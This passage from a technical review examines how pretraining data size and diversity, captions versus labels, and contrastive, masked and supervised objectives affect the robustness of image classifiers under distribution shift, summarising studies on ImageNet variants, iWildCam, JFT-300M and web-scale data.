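| ImageNet-V2 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 41.9 | 60.8 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.1 | 62.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.3 | 48.9 | 11.6 | 3.8 |

On ImageNet-V2, the gain is within sampling error of the prediction. It is more than twice the prediction on renditions and more than three times the prediction on sketches. The slopes are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain gains so far above the prediction. Something in ImageNet-21k apparently helps a network recognise drawings, beyond the effect of higher accuracy on photographs. Differences between the two training recipes could account for part of the gain.

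More pretraining data did not help models find cars in street photographs. With full fine-tuning, the ConvNeXt-B scored 55.5 after pretraining on ImageNet-1k and 52.4 after ImageNet-21k. The CLIP ViT-B, pretrained on 2.32 billion images, scored 38.1, within 0.1 points of the supervised ImageNet-1k ViT-B.

### Which property of the data matters?

ImageNet-21k has more images, more classes and more variety than ImageNet-1k. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied such properties separately in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained standard convolutional networks on labeled images for 90 epochs, then fine-tuned them on all 129,809 training photographs in iWildCam.

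The researchers tested each network on photographs from the cameras in the training set, taken on different days from the training photographs, and on photographs from new cameras. For each version of the pretraining data, they plotted macro F1 on the new cameras against macro F1 on the familiar ones, using several architectures at several stages of fine-tuning, and fitted a line. A higher line means a better score on new cameras for the same score on familiar ones, which is higher effective robustness. The line for networks pretrained on ImageNet is much higher than the line for networks trained from scratch on iWildCam.

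| Change to the pretraining data | What stays fixed | Change in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer ImageNet images | 1,000 classes | Falls, and at 5,000 images is about the same as with no pretraining |
| 1,000 classes merged into 232 | The images | Falls slightly |
| 1,000 classes merged into 17 or 5 | The images | Falls further, but stays well above no pretraining |
| Only animals or only objects | About 600,000 images | No difference between the two |
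| Four times as many classes, with fewer images in each | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | None |
| 4, 8 or 12 kinds of thing in each class | 16 classes and the total number of images | None |
| iNaturalist's plants and animals in place of ImageNet | Number of images | None |
| Computer-generated fractals | Number of images | Falls sharply, but stays above no pretraining |
| Images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Number of images | None at 150,000, a slight fall at 1.2 million |

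Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the number of pretraining images matters most. Yet even 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number of photographs used for fine-tuning, gave a clear improvement over training from scratch.

Pretraining on animals gave slightly higher F1 scores than pretraining on objects but no extra effective robustness, which is surprising because iWildCam contains only animals. Photographs of objects could have contained animals too, so Ramanujan and colleagues checked 20,000 ImageNet photographs with multiple labels and found that only 1.1% showed both animals and objects. They suggest that a varied set of classes teaches a network to ignore irrelevant changes, whatever the classes are. This does not fully extend to fractals, which came in as many classes as ImageNet but helped much less.

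Most of these networks had supervised pretraining, but Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned five CLIP models. Two were ResNet-50s, each pretrained on 15 million captioned images from a different source, and three were vision transformers pretrained on 400 million. All five lay on the same line as the networks with supervised pretraining on ImageNet, so a network's score at familiar cameras was enough to predict its score at new ones, whether it had learned from captions or labels.

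This is good evidence against a special robustness benefit from CLIP's objective on iWildCam. It also suggests that the benefit of more images levels off, since 15 million and 400 million images gave no higher effective robustness than ImageNet's 1.28 million. It is possible, but less likely, that CLIP's objective reduces robustness and its larger dataset makes up for it. The experiment doesn't cover DINO, MoCo or MAE. CLIP is contrastive, but it matches images with captions instead of matching two views of an image, and the captions give it information about the content that those methods don't get.

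The emphasis on quantity may also be specific to iWildCam. According to Ramanujan and colleagues, pretraining didn't raise the line on FMoW and made no clear difference for most pairs of DomainNet styles. When models were fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, however, pretraining on 25,000 images gave the same gain as 150,000, well below the gain from all of ImageNet. Merging the 1,000 classes into 232 removed the gain, although the same change hardly mattered on iWildCam.

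### Does dataset size change effective robustness?

Taori and colleagues found that training on a random fraction of ImageNet lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, saw the same pattern on other datasets, where networks trained from scratch on subsets of different sizes often fall on one line when out-of-distribution accuracy is plotted against in-distribution accuracy. But Ramanujan and colleagues found that pretraining on fewer images lowers effective robustness.

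The findings are compatible because the researchers removed images from different stages of training.

| Experiment | Images removed from | Other training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-V2 | The task's own training set | None | Unchanged |
| Ramanujan and colleagues, iWildCam | The pretraining set, from 1.28 million down to 5,000 | All 129,809 iWildCam photographs | Falls |
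| Ramanujan and colleagues, CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch | The pretraining set, from 100 million down to 10 million | None | Unchanged |

Training a network from scratch on half of the iWildCam photographs gives it fewer examples from the same cameras. Its scores on familiar and new cameras both fall, and together they stay on the same line.

Discarding pretraining images instead leaves the network with every iWildCam photograph for learning the familiar cameras, but it sees fewer scenes, lighting conditions and objects that those cameras never recorded. Seeing these helps most at new cameras, so the score there falls further than would be expected from the score at familiar cameras. With only 5,000 pretraining images, the network learns so little before fine-tuning that its scores fall on the line for networks trained from scratch.

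In the CLIP experiment in the last row, the networks classified ImageNet images directly from the class names, without fine-tuning. Ten times as much data made no significant difference to the line. Even the smallest set, with 10 million images, gave far more effective robustness than training on ImageNet from scratch. The lack of a significant difference fits the pattern Taori and colleagues found, because random subsets of one source contain the same kinds of image. It is also consistent with the benefit levelling off after the first few million images. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that much larger differences in size would be needed to see an effect.

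### Which failures can more pretraining data repair?

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons why a network may fail under shift. The test data may contain something absent from the training data, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken by day. Or the network may have learned a bias from the training data, such as treating an indoor background as evidence for a cat. They argue that pretraining helps with the first problem but not the second.

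Their argument starts with a linear classifier that gives an image *x* the score *w* · *x* and chooses between two classes by the sign. Suppose that all the training images lie in a subspace *W*, meaning that some features never vary in the training data. If the logistic loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

$$\hat{w}=w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

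The first term, $w^{*}$, depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights at right angles to *W*. Training never changes this second term, because each step adds only multiples of the training images to the weights, and those images lie in *W*.

Suppose a classifier scores photographs by $w_s s+w_d d$, where *s* is shape and *d* is darkness, and labels positive scores "cat" and negative scores "dog". Cats have *s* = 1, dogs have *s* = −1, and every training photograph was taken by day, so *d* = 0. Training brings $w_s$ to, say, 2 from any starting point but doesn't change $w_d$. A photograph of a dog at night has *s* = −1 and *d* = 1. If $w_d$ started at a random value of 3, the score is −2 + 3 = 1, and the classifier calls the dog a cat. If pretraining had already set $w_d$ to 0, the score is −2, and the classifier correctly calls it a dog.

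Now suppose that the training photographs include both day and night, but most of the night ones show cats. Darkness then helps to predict the label, so training determines $w_d$ and reaches the same value from any starting point. Pretraining therefore makes no difference. This result is only a source of hypotheses about real networks, because a deep network is not a linear classifier and real fine-tuning stops before reaching an exact minimum.

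Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by altering ImageNet in four ways. Two alterations created biases without introducing anything new at test time. In the first, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while all test images had random tints. In the second, half of the classes were rare in training and common in the test. The other two introduced something new at test time, by tinting only the test images or by turning them upside down.

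They fine-tuned a CLIP network and a supervised one and compared both with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch. Both pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tints and the upside-down images, and almost none to the two biases. But when 90% of the training images had a class-specific tint, pretraining did help somewhat, perhaps because random tints were then so rare that they were almost new.

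This may explain why ImageNet-21k gave such a large gain on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land are so rare in the training data that they are nearly new to the network.

Natural test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar images. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from images in a shifted test set. If the classifier gives an image a probability *q* of coming from ImageNet, and it learned from $n_{\text{ref}}$ ImageNet photographs and $n_{\text{shift}}$ shifted images, then

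$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{ref}}^{-1}}{n_{\text{shift}}^{-1}}$$

This ratio estimates how much more likely the image is under ImageNet's distribution than under the shifted one. An image counted as unfamiliar if its ratio was below 0.2. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,000 sketches, a sketch with *q* = 0.1 has a ratio of 0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, so it counts as unfamiliar.

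They then compared 55 pretrained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a linear baseline from 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. On ImageNet-V2, they had very little effective robustness on either group. The best of the 55 gained only 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2 as a whole, even though the largest has a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. This fits Recht and colleagues' view that ImageNet-V2's images are only slightly harder.

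The 55 networks include some with supervised pretraining and some with CLIP pretraining, so switching between those objectives doesn't solve the problem either. Fang and colleagues' figures for CLIP without fine-tuning on ImageNet show six points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. This seems to conflict with the result from the 55 networks, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks. In a separate test with one of their biased datasets, very light fine-tuning preserved some of CLIP's effective robustness but lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

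When fine-tuning data is biased, changing that data can help more than further pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. After fine-tuning on the whole dataset, CLIP had almost no effective robustness to this bias. They then made a set of 64 portraits of women, pairing each original with a copy edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning on these 64 images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, including on men, who were not in the set. Networks trained from scratch on such edited portraits also became more robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

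## Do the differences persist on other datasets when the images are identical?

Models pretrained with different objectives still differ in accuracy when they learn from identical images, by nearly 20 points in one test of frozen features. There is much less evidence that they differ in robustness beyond what accuracy predicts. Two of the four studies in this section test robustness to distribution shift, and only one of those includes supervised training on the same images.

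### Captions and labels on the same photographs

Fang and colleagues wanted to know why CLIP is so robust. CLIP differs from a supervised ImageNet network in its contrastive loss, its use of captions and its training images. To separate the effects of these differences, they needed photographs with both captions and class labels.

Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, where photographers add titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues looked up this text for 642,147 Flickr images in ImageNet's classes. They removed images outside the ImageNet-1k training set and captions with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, or 36% of ImageNet-1k. For 94% of them, the text includes the class name.

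They trained two kinds of network on these images. One was a small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, which learned to match images with captions. The other had the same image encoder with a linear classifier on top, and learned the class labels through cross-entropy. They also trained both kinds on smaller, class-balanced subsets, which allows comparisons between networks of similar accuracy. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

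| Training signal and loss | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, contrastive | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, cross-entropy | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, cross-entropy | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, cross-entropy | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

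The network trained on captions has an ImageNet accuracy between those of the networks trained on 30% and 40% of the labels. Interpolating between those two predicts that a supervised network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score 25.3% on ImageNet-V2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The caption network scores 1.0 to 1.4 points lower on the first three and 2.2 points higher on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no general gain in robustness over labels, and Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from plots of all the subsets.

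Captions might have helped more with a better text encoder. To test this, the researchers gave the small CLIP model the frozen text encoder from OpenAI's original CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness, meaning robustness for a given accuracy, didn't improve.

### Changing only the loss

The comparison above changes both the loss and the information given to the network, since captions and class labels differ in content. Another experiment by Fang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the loss. They replaced every caption with a standard phrase containing the class name, such as "a photo of a goldfish", so the contrastive network had the same information as the supervised one.

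| Loss | Augmentation | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, with class names | Weak | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Cross-entropy | Weak | 48.7 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, with class names | Stronger | 59.0 | 47.6 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Stronger | 54.2 | 45.0 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.7 |

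The contrastive networks are more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches and ObjectNet. With stronger augmentation (wider random crops and flips), the contrastive network leads by 4.8 points on ImageNet and trails by 2.4 on ImageNet-R. If anything, the contrastive loss made the network less robust relative to its ImageNet accuracy.

The training recipes could also explain this, because the contrastive networks trained for 32 passes with AdamW and the supervised ones for 90 passes with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Fang and colleagues also report that a contrastive network trained on all of ImageNet with class names behaves like an ordinary classifier, which suggests the disadvantage doesn't persist with more data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the contrastive loss has no benefit of its own here than that it is harmful.

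The wording of the class phrases didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model, the researchers varied the phrases and class names, sometimes adding random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier much less accurate. Replacing some of its answers with random guesses had the same effect. For example, a classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNet-V2 would score about 37.5% and 31.5% if it guessed on half of the images. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 6, but the classifier would be worse on both sets.

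### SimCLR on CLIP's images

The experiments on ImageNet-Captions don't test SimCLR, which matches two views of an image. To test it, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Networks trained on this set have higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

They started with a ViT-B that another group had pretrained with SimCLR on these images, without the text. To turn it into an ImageNet classifier, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. They kept an image only if its caption named exactly one class, and used that class as the label. This left 1.7 million labelled images, or 11.4% of the dataset, in 953 classes that ranged in size from one image to 280,351. They fine-tuned the network on these images for one pass, sampling the classes equally.

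| ViT-B trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

CLIP is slightly more accurate on both, but each network loses about 47% of its ImageNet accuracy under shift. The SimCLR network was therefore about as robust as CLIP when trained on the same images, although it used the text of only about a ninth of them and had no language model. This is evidence that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its images.

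SimCLR pretraining was essential for accuracy in this experiment. With a simpler version of the fine-tuning recipe, the pretrained network reached 32.1% on ImageNet after one pass, while a network trained from scratch reached 3.6% after one pass and 5.7% after 20. This doesn't show that SimCLR is better than supervised pretraining, because SimCLR pretraining used all 14.8 million images, while the network trained from scratch had only the 1.7 million with labels. The labels probably also contain errors, since a caption can name something that the photograph doesn't show. The right comparison would be a supervised network trained on accurate labels for all of YFCC-15M, but no such labels exist.

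### What these experiments rule out

Fang and colleagues tested SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by matching views, and found little or no effective robustness when they were pretrained on ImageNet. This held even though the methods differ in their augmentations and in how they avoid collapse. Together with the YFCC result, this makes it unlikely that view matching explains the large robustness gains of models such as CLIP on natural shifts.

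The experiments don't show whether view matching helps with corrupted images, because none of the test sets contained artificial blur, noise or compression. They therefore don't contradict the finding that DINO and MoCo v3 did better than MAE on ImageNet-C when all three were trained on ImageNet-1k. The networks trained on captions and on labels also had low accuracy. The caption network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 2.7%, which is so close to zero that a real difference in robustness could be hard to see.

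Masked pretraining is a partial exception to the negative result. In an appendix, Fang and colleagues also evaluate He and colleagues' MAE models and find higher effective robustness than with the other ImageNet methods, though still far less than with CLIP. They call the source of this robustness an open question. Because He and colleagues trained these models, the finding doesn't independently confirm the unexplained lead that MAE's ViT-H has on renditions and sketches. Independent confirmation would require large masked networks that another group pretrained and fine-tuned.

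### Contrastive and masked losses on 300 million images

In *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022) compared contrastive and masked pretraining on JFT-300M, a much larger collection of about 300 million varied images. They pretrained ViT-L networks with SimCLR, MAE and a combined method called CAN.

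CAN makes two views of each image with SimCLR's alterations, adds random noise to them and hides half of the patches in each. The network then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAN}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixels}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}},\qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1$$

The training loss combines a contrastive loss like SimCLR's, the error in predicting the hidden patches, as in MAE, and the error in predicting the noise added to the visible patches. The best contrastive weight was only 0.03, but the losses were more balanced than that number suggests, because the contrastive loss was about 56 times as large as the pixel loss at the end of training.

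All three methods trained for 21 passes over JFT-300M, or about 6.4 billion images, which is equivalent to 5,000 passes over ImageNet. The next table compares their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with the accuracy after 800 passes over ImageNet-1k. The MAE networks are Mishra and colleagues' own versions.

| ViT-L | ImageNet-1k, linear probe | ImageNet-1k, fine-tuned | JFT-300M, linear probe | JFT-300M, fine-tuned |
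|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 73.9% | 83.4% | 73.4% | 85.5% |
| MAE | 71.4% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 85.4% |
| CAN | 76.2% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 86.1% |

With frozen features, SimCLR's lead over MAE grows from 2.5 points on ImageNet-1k to 9.3 points on JFT-300M. After fine-tuning, the two are almost equal on both datasets. So the difference between the objectives persists on other images, but mostly in how easily a linear classifier can use the features.

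To test robustness to distribution shift, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-Ls on ImageNet and evaluated them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, among others. They present the scores only in charts. They report that CAN beat both SimCLR and MAE in nearly all cases after pretraining on either dataset, and conclude that it is more robust to distribution shift.

CAN was also more accurate on ordinary images, which could account for its lead under shift. After pretraining on JFT-300M, it was 0.7 points ahead of MAE on ImageNet. By the rough slopes used earlier, that difference alone would predict a lead of at least 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, about 1.7 on ImageNet-R and 0.8 on ImageNet-V2. Mishra and colleagues don't calculate effective robustness, so their experiment shows that CAN gave the best classifier under shift, but not that combining the losses adds robustness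 beyond what its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict.

SimCLR and MAE would make a cleaner comparison, since their fine-tuned accuracies differ by only 0.1 points on JFT-300M. Any large difference between them under shift would be hard to attribute to ordinary accuracy. Mishra and colleagues focus on CAN and don't discuss which of the two did better.

Mishra and colleagues' MAE baseline also seems weak. It reached 83.7% after 800 passes over ImageNet-1k, while He and colleagues reached 84.9% with the same architecture and number of passes. CAN beat the baseline by one point but is 0.2 points below He and colleagues' result. Even when pretrained on JFT-300M, Mishra and colleagues' MAE was half a point less accurate than He and colleagues' longest-trained ViT-L, which was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k.

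Differences in training may explain this. MAE became unstable in long runs on JFT-300M, so the researchers cut its learning rate by three quarters. They also list SimCLR's colour changes and blur among MAE's settings, although He and colleagues used only crops and flips and found that colour changes lowered MAE's accuracy. If the list is correct, all three methods had the same augmentations, which makes the comparison of losses cleaner but puts MAE at a disadvantage.

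The only comparison with supervised training uses different data. A CAN ViT-B pretrained on JFT-300M did considerably better under distribution shift than a supervised ViT-B trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. CAN also beat PyramidAT, a method that trains on images altered to mislead the network, in six of seven tests. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the networks aren't exactly comparable, because only CAN was trained on the extra 300 million images. JFT-300M has labels, so a supervised ViT-L trained on it could have shown whether the loss or the data caused the improvement.

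### Two billion web images

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with masked modelling (MAE), self-distillation (DINOv2) and CLIP at a larger scale. All three methods used the same two billion images from MetaCLIP, a public collection of web images with captions, but only CLIP used the captions. The networks had between one and seven billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than ViT-H.

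The main test was visual question answering. Fan and colleagues froze each network and passed its features to a language model, which they trained to answer questions about images. The score is the average over 16 sets of questions, covering subjects such as everyday scenes, science diagrams, charts and the positions of objects.

| Parameters | DINOv2 objective | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
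| 2 billion | 50.8 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 50.9 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | – | 53.0 |

CLIP leads by about three points at the smallest model size, but the DINOv2 network overtakes it at five billion parameters. Like supervised vision transformers on ImageNet-1k, CLIP hardly improves with size. A comparison at only one or two billion parameters would have suggested that captions are necessary for good results on these tasks.

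Networks trained with different objectives also learn different things from the same images. At five billion parameters, MAE scores 33.8 on questions about charts, compared with 27.0 for the DINOv2 network and 30.0 for CLIP. On MMBench, a general set of questions, MAE scores about five points lower than both. Reconstructing pixels may preserve the shapes of letters and lines better than matching views does.

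For questions about charts and documents, changing the training images had a larger effect than adding captions. The DINOv2 network with two billion parameters scored 26.8 on these questions, and CLIP scored 36.1. When Fan and colleagues trained the DINOv2 network on only the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeating them so that it still saw two billion images in total, its score rose to 40.4.

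None of these tests measures robustness to distribution shift, because Fan and colleagues didn't fit a classifier on one distribution and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on another. Besides the questions, they tested ordinary ImageNet accuracy, segmentation and depth estimation, and in each case the classifier or language model learned from labelled data for that kind of task. The study also has no network trained on class labels.

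Fan and colleagues already fitted linear classifiers on ImageNet for the DINOv2 networks, so they could test robustness with little extra work by running the same classifiers on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The web images used for pretraining certainly include drawings, but the DINOv2, MAE and CLIP networks all learned from the same images. A difference in their robustness would therefore still be informative if the MAE and CLIP networks had the same kind of classifier.

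### Video frames with a fixed number of updates

Englert and Dubbelman's comparison on video frames used the same images, encoder (a ViT-B) and number of updates for every method. The frames came from Kinetics-700, a collection of clips of human actions. The table includes I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels. All scores are percentages from frozen networks, and higher is better.

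| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Street segmentation | Action recognition | Camera rotation | Point tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| I-JEPA | 48.3 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| MAE | 42.7 | 25.1 | 53.4 | 86.2 | 70.3 |

DINOv2 is far better than MAE at recognising objects and actions but far worse at estimating how the camera turned between frames, so a single ranking of their features would hide this difference. The results fit their losses, since DINOv2 is trained to match crops from different parts of an image, which rewards ignoring position, while MAE is trained to place each predicted pixel correctly.

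Adding MAE's loss to DINOv2's raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.2% to 62.8% and improved segmentation on all three datasets by 0.4 to 0.7 points. CAN also outperformed either of its main components. Contrastive-style and masked losses therefore seem to complement each other on two very different sets of images, but the gains on Kinetics-700 are small, and Englert and Dubbelman limit their claims to short training.

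This study doesn't test distribution shift either. The networks learned from video frames before classifying ImageNet photographs, but the final classifier was fitted on ImageNet labels and tested on images from the same source. Like the comparison on web images, it included no supervised network. The 19.5-point gap between DINOv2 and MAE on ImageNet is a difference in the accuracy of frozen features, so it doesn't show which network would lose more accuracy on sketches or corrupted photographs.

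### Equal images are not equal training

Pretraining on the same images removes the largest confounder in comparisons of public models, but the methods can still use very different amounts of computation. In one pass over the images, SimCLR's encoder processes eight times as many patches as MAE's and twice as many as CAN's. Mishra and colleagues calculate that SimCLR needs 70% more computation than CAN for a ViT-L.

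SimCLR's lead over MAE on JFT-300M would probably shrink if both methods used the same amount of computation. When training was extended from the equivalent of 1,600 passes over ImageNet to 5,000, MAE's linear-probe accuracy rose from 50.5% to 64.1%, while SimCLR's rose only from 73.1% to 73.4%. MAE was still improving quickly when training stopped, and it could have made many more passes with the computation SimCLR used for 5,000, though it would still have needed to gain about nine points to match SimCLR.

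Englert and Dubbelman point out that equal numbers of updates don't mean equal computation or training time, because their objectives process different numbers of views or frames and use different extra modules. Their runs took between 144 and 224 GPU-hours, a difference of up to 56%.

Whether to match images or computation depends on which is in shorter supply. A hospital with 50,000 scans can train for more passes with an objective that needs less computation per pass, but it can't easily get more scans, so it should compare the best result each objective reaches on those it has. A laboratory with billions of web images and a fixed amount of computation should compare objectives at equal computation, even if one of them sees more images than another.

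Labels and captions also add information that isn't in the images, such as which photographs people would group together. If supervised pretraining did better on identical images, this extra information could be the reason, rather than the form of its loss. The experiment with class names in place of captions avoids this problem by giving both losses the same information, and it found no robustness advantage for the contrastive loss.

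The labels used in supervised pretraining give less of an advantage when the classifiers are fine-tuned, because networks pretrained without labels receive the same task labels before the test. The networks then differ in when they receive labels and for how many images. On ImageNet-1k, every pretraining image also has a label for fine-tuning. On JFT-300M, a supervised network could use labels for 300 million images, while SimCLR and MAE would receive labels only for the 1.28 million images in ImageNet. Better results from supervised pretraining on JFT-300M would show that the additional labels are useful, but not that cross-entropy is a more robust objective.

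The choice of images can also favour one objective. YFCC-15M contains only images with English text, because its makers selected it for training CLIP. SimCLR could also have used the other images in the larger Flickr collection. A fair test of what each method can do in practice might therefore give SimCLR more images than CLIP, but a test of the losses alone has to use the same images for both.

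## Which part of an objective changes robustness?

Changing the images a network receives during training has the clearest causal effect on robustness. Adding class labels to masked pretraining may also help, but the published gain could come from differences between test procedures. Contrastive and masked networks spread their attention over an image differently, but directly altering this spread in an experiment did not detectably change robustness.

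Published MoCo and MAE networks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which part of the objective changes robustness. Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed give better evidence.

### What contrastive and masked networks learn

Each layer of a vision transformer updates every patch's features with information from the other patches, and attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared these weights in two ViT-Bs, one pretrained on ImageNet-1k with MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM.

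Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. If half of a patch's attention weight is on itself and half is on a patch 32 pixels away, its attention distance is 16 pixels. MoCo's measured attention distance was much larger than SimMIM's, especially in the later layers.

They also measured how far attention depends on the patch being updated. If *q* is that patch and *k* is a patch it draws on, the normalised mutual information is

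$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where *I* is the mutual information of *q* and *k*, and *H* is the entropy of each. The value is 0 if all patches attend to the same places and 1 if each patch attends only to itself. In the later layers, MoCo's value was far lower than SimMIM's. MoCo's attention traced the shape of the main object, and the shape was almost identical for patches in different parts of the image.

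DINO resembled MoCo on both measures, and MAE resembled SimMIM. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar contrast mathematically, in which MAE learns diverse attention patterns while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

SimMIM's features also had more high-frequency content, meaning that they changed more over short distances within an image. Park and colleagues conclude that contrastive training captures mainly shape and masked modelling mainly texture.

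This comparison of MoCo and SimMIM includes only two narrow tests of robustness, with results shown in charts. The first used Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs whose textures an algorithm has replaced. With linear probes, MoCo relied more on shape than a supervised network did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. The second added random noise at selected frequencies, and SimMIM lost considerably more accuracy than MoCo when the noise was fine-grained. Both differences remained after full fine-tuning but were much smaller.

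The noise result fits MAE's poor mCE at ViT-B. But MoCo also differs from MAE in training on images with altered colours, so the result doesn't show that the attention pattern or the masked loss causes the weakness. A preference for texture is a poor guide to accuracy on drawings. After fine-tuning, MAE's ViT-B scored about a point higher than MoCo v3's on ImageNet-R, although drawings lack the texture of photographs.

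In one experiment, Park and colleagues restricted MoCo's attention so that each patch could draw only on its neighbours. This lowered linear-probe accuracy and raised fine-tuned accuracy, making MoCo behave more like a masked network. They also trained on a weighted sum of the MoCo and SimMIM losses, which gave higher accuracy than either loss alone, as CAN's combined loss did. Both experiments show effects on ordinary accuracy but don't establish whether robustness changes.

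### MAE under blur and occlusion

In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) tested a fine-tuned MAE ViT-B on 50 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. The model classified 89.8% correctly with the weakest Gaussian blur, which mixes areas of 5 × 5 pixels, and still classified 80.8% correctly with the strongest, which mixes areas of 11 × 11 pixels.

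They also hid patches of each photograph, starting with those that contributed most to the prediction. Accuracy remained high with half of the patches hidden, dropped sharply once more than 60% were hidden, and was 60.8% with 90% hidden. Some tolerance is expected because this test resembles MAE's pretraining, which hides 75% of the patches.

The study didn't test a supervised ViT-B under the same blur and occlusion, so we can't tell from its results whether masked pretraining caused the tolerance. The architecture or fine-tuning could also explain it. On ImageNet-C, He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B did better than their MAE.

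Shrivastava and colleagues link MAE's accuracy to the stability of its features. Under the strongest blur, the cosine similarity between an image's clean and blurred features averaged about 0.92 for correctly classified images and 0.29 for misclassified ones. This correlation is close to a restatement of the accuracy result, because the classifier uses these features to predict the label, and an image whose features hardly change will usually get the same prediction.

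MAE still recognised most of the photographs in the blur test, which removes fine detail. But on ImageNet-C, its accuracy fell more steeply under noise, which adds false detail. False detail can apparently cause errors even where MAE doesn't need the true detail.

The two studies' findings conflict on how local MAE's attention is. Park and colleagues found that it was more local than that of contrastive networks, but Shrivastava and colleagues measured attention distances of about 80 to 120 pixels in every layer. Attending equally to all patches of a 224 × 224 pixel image gives about 117 pixels, so a contrastive network could not attend much more globally. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that masked networks attend locally is a weak basis for explaining their robustness.

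### Adding labels to masked pretraining

*SupMAE* adds a classifier to MAE during pretraining. The classifier uses the average features of the visible patches to predict the image's class, and the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

SupMAE is then fine-tuned the same way as MAE. Both networks learn from the same ImageNet labels, but SupMAE starts using them earlier.

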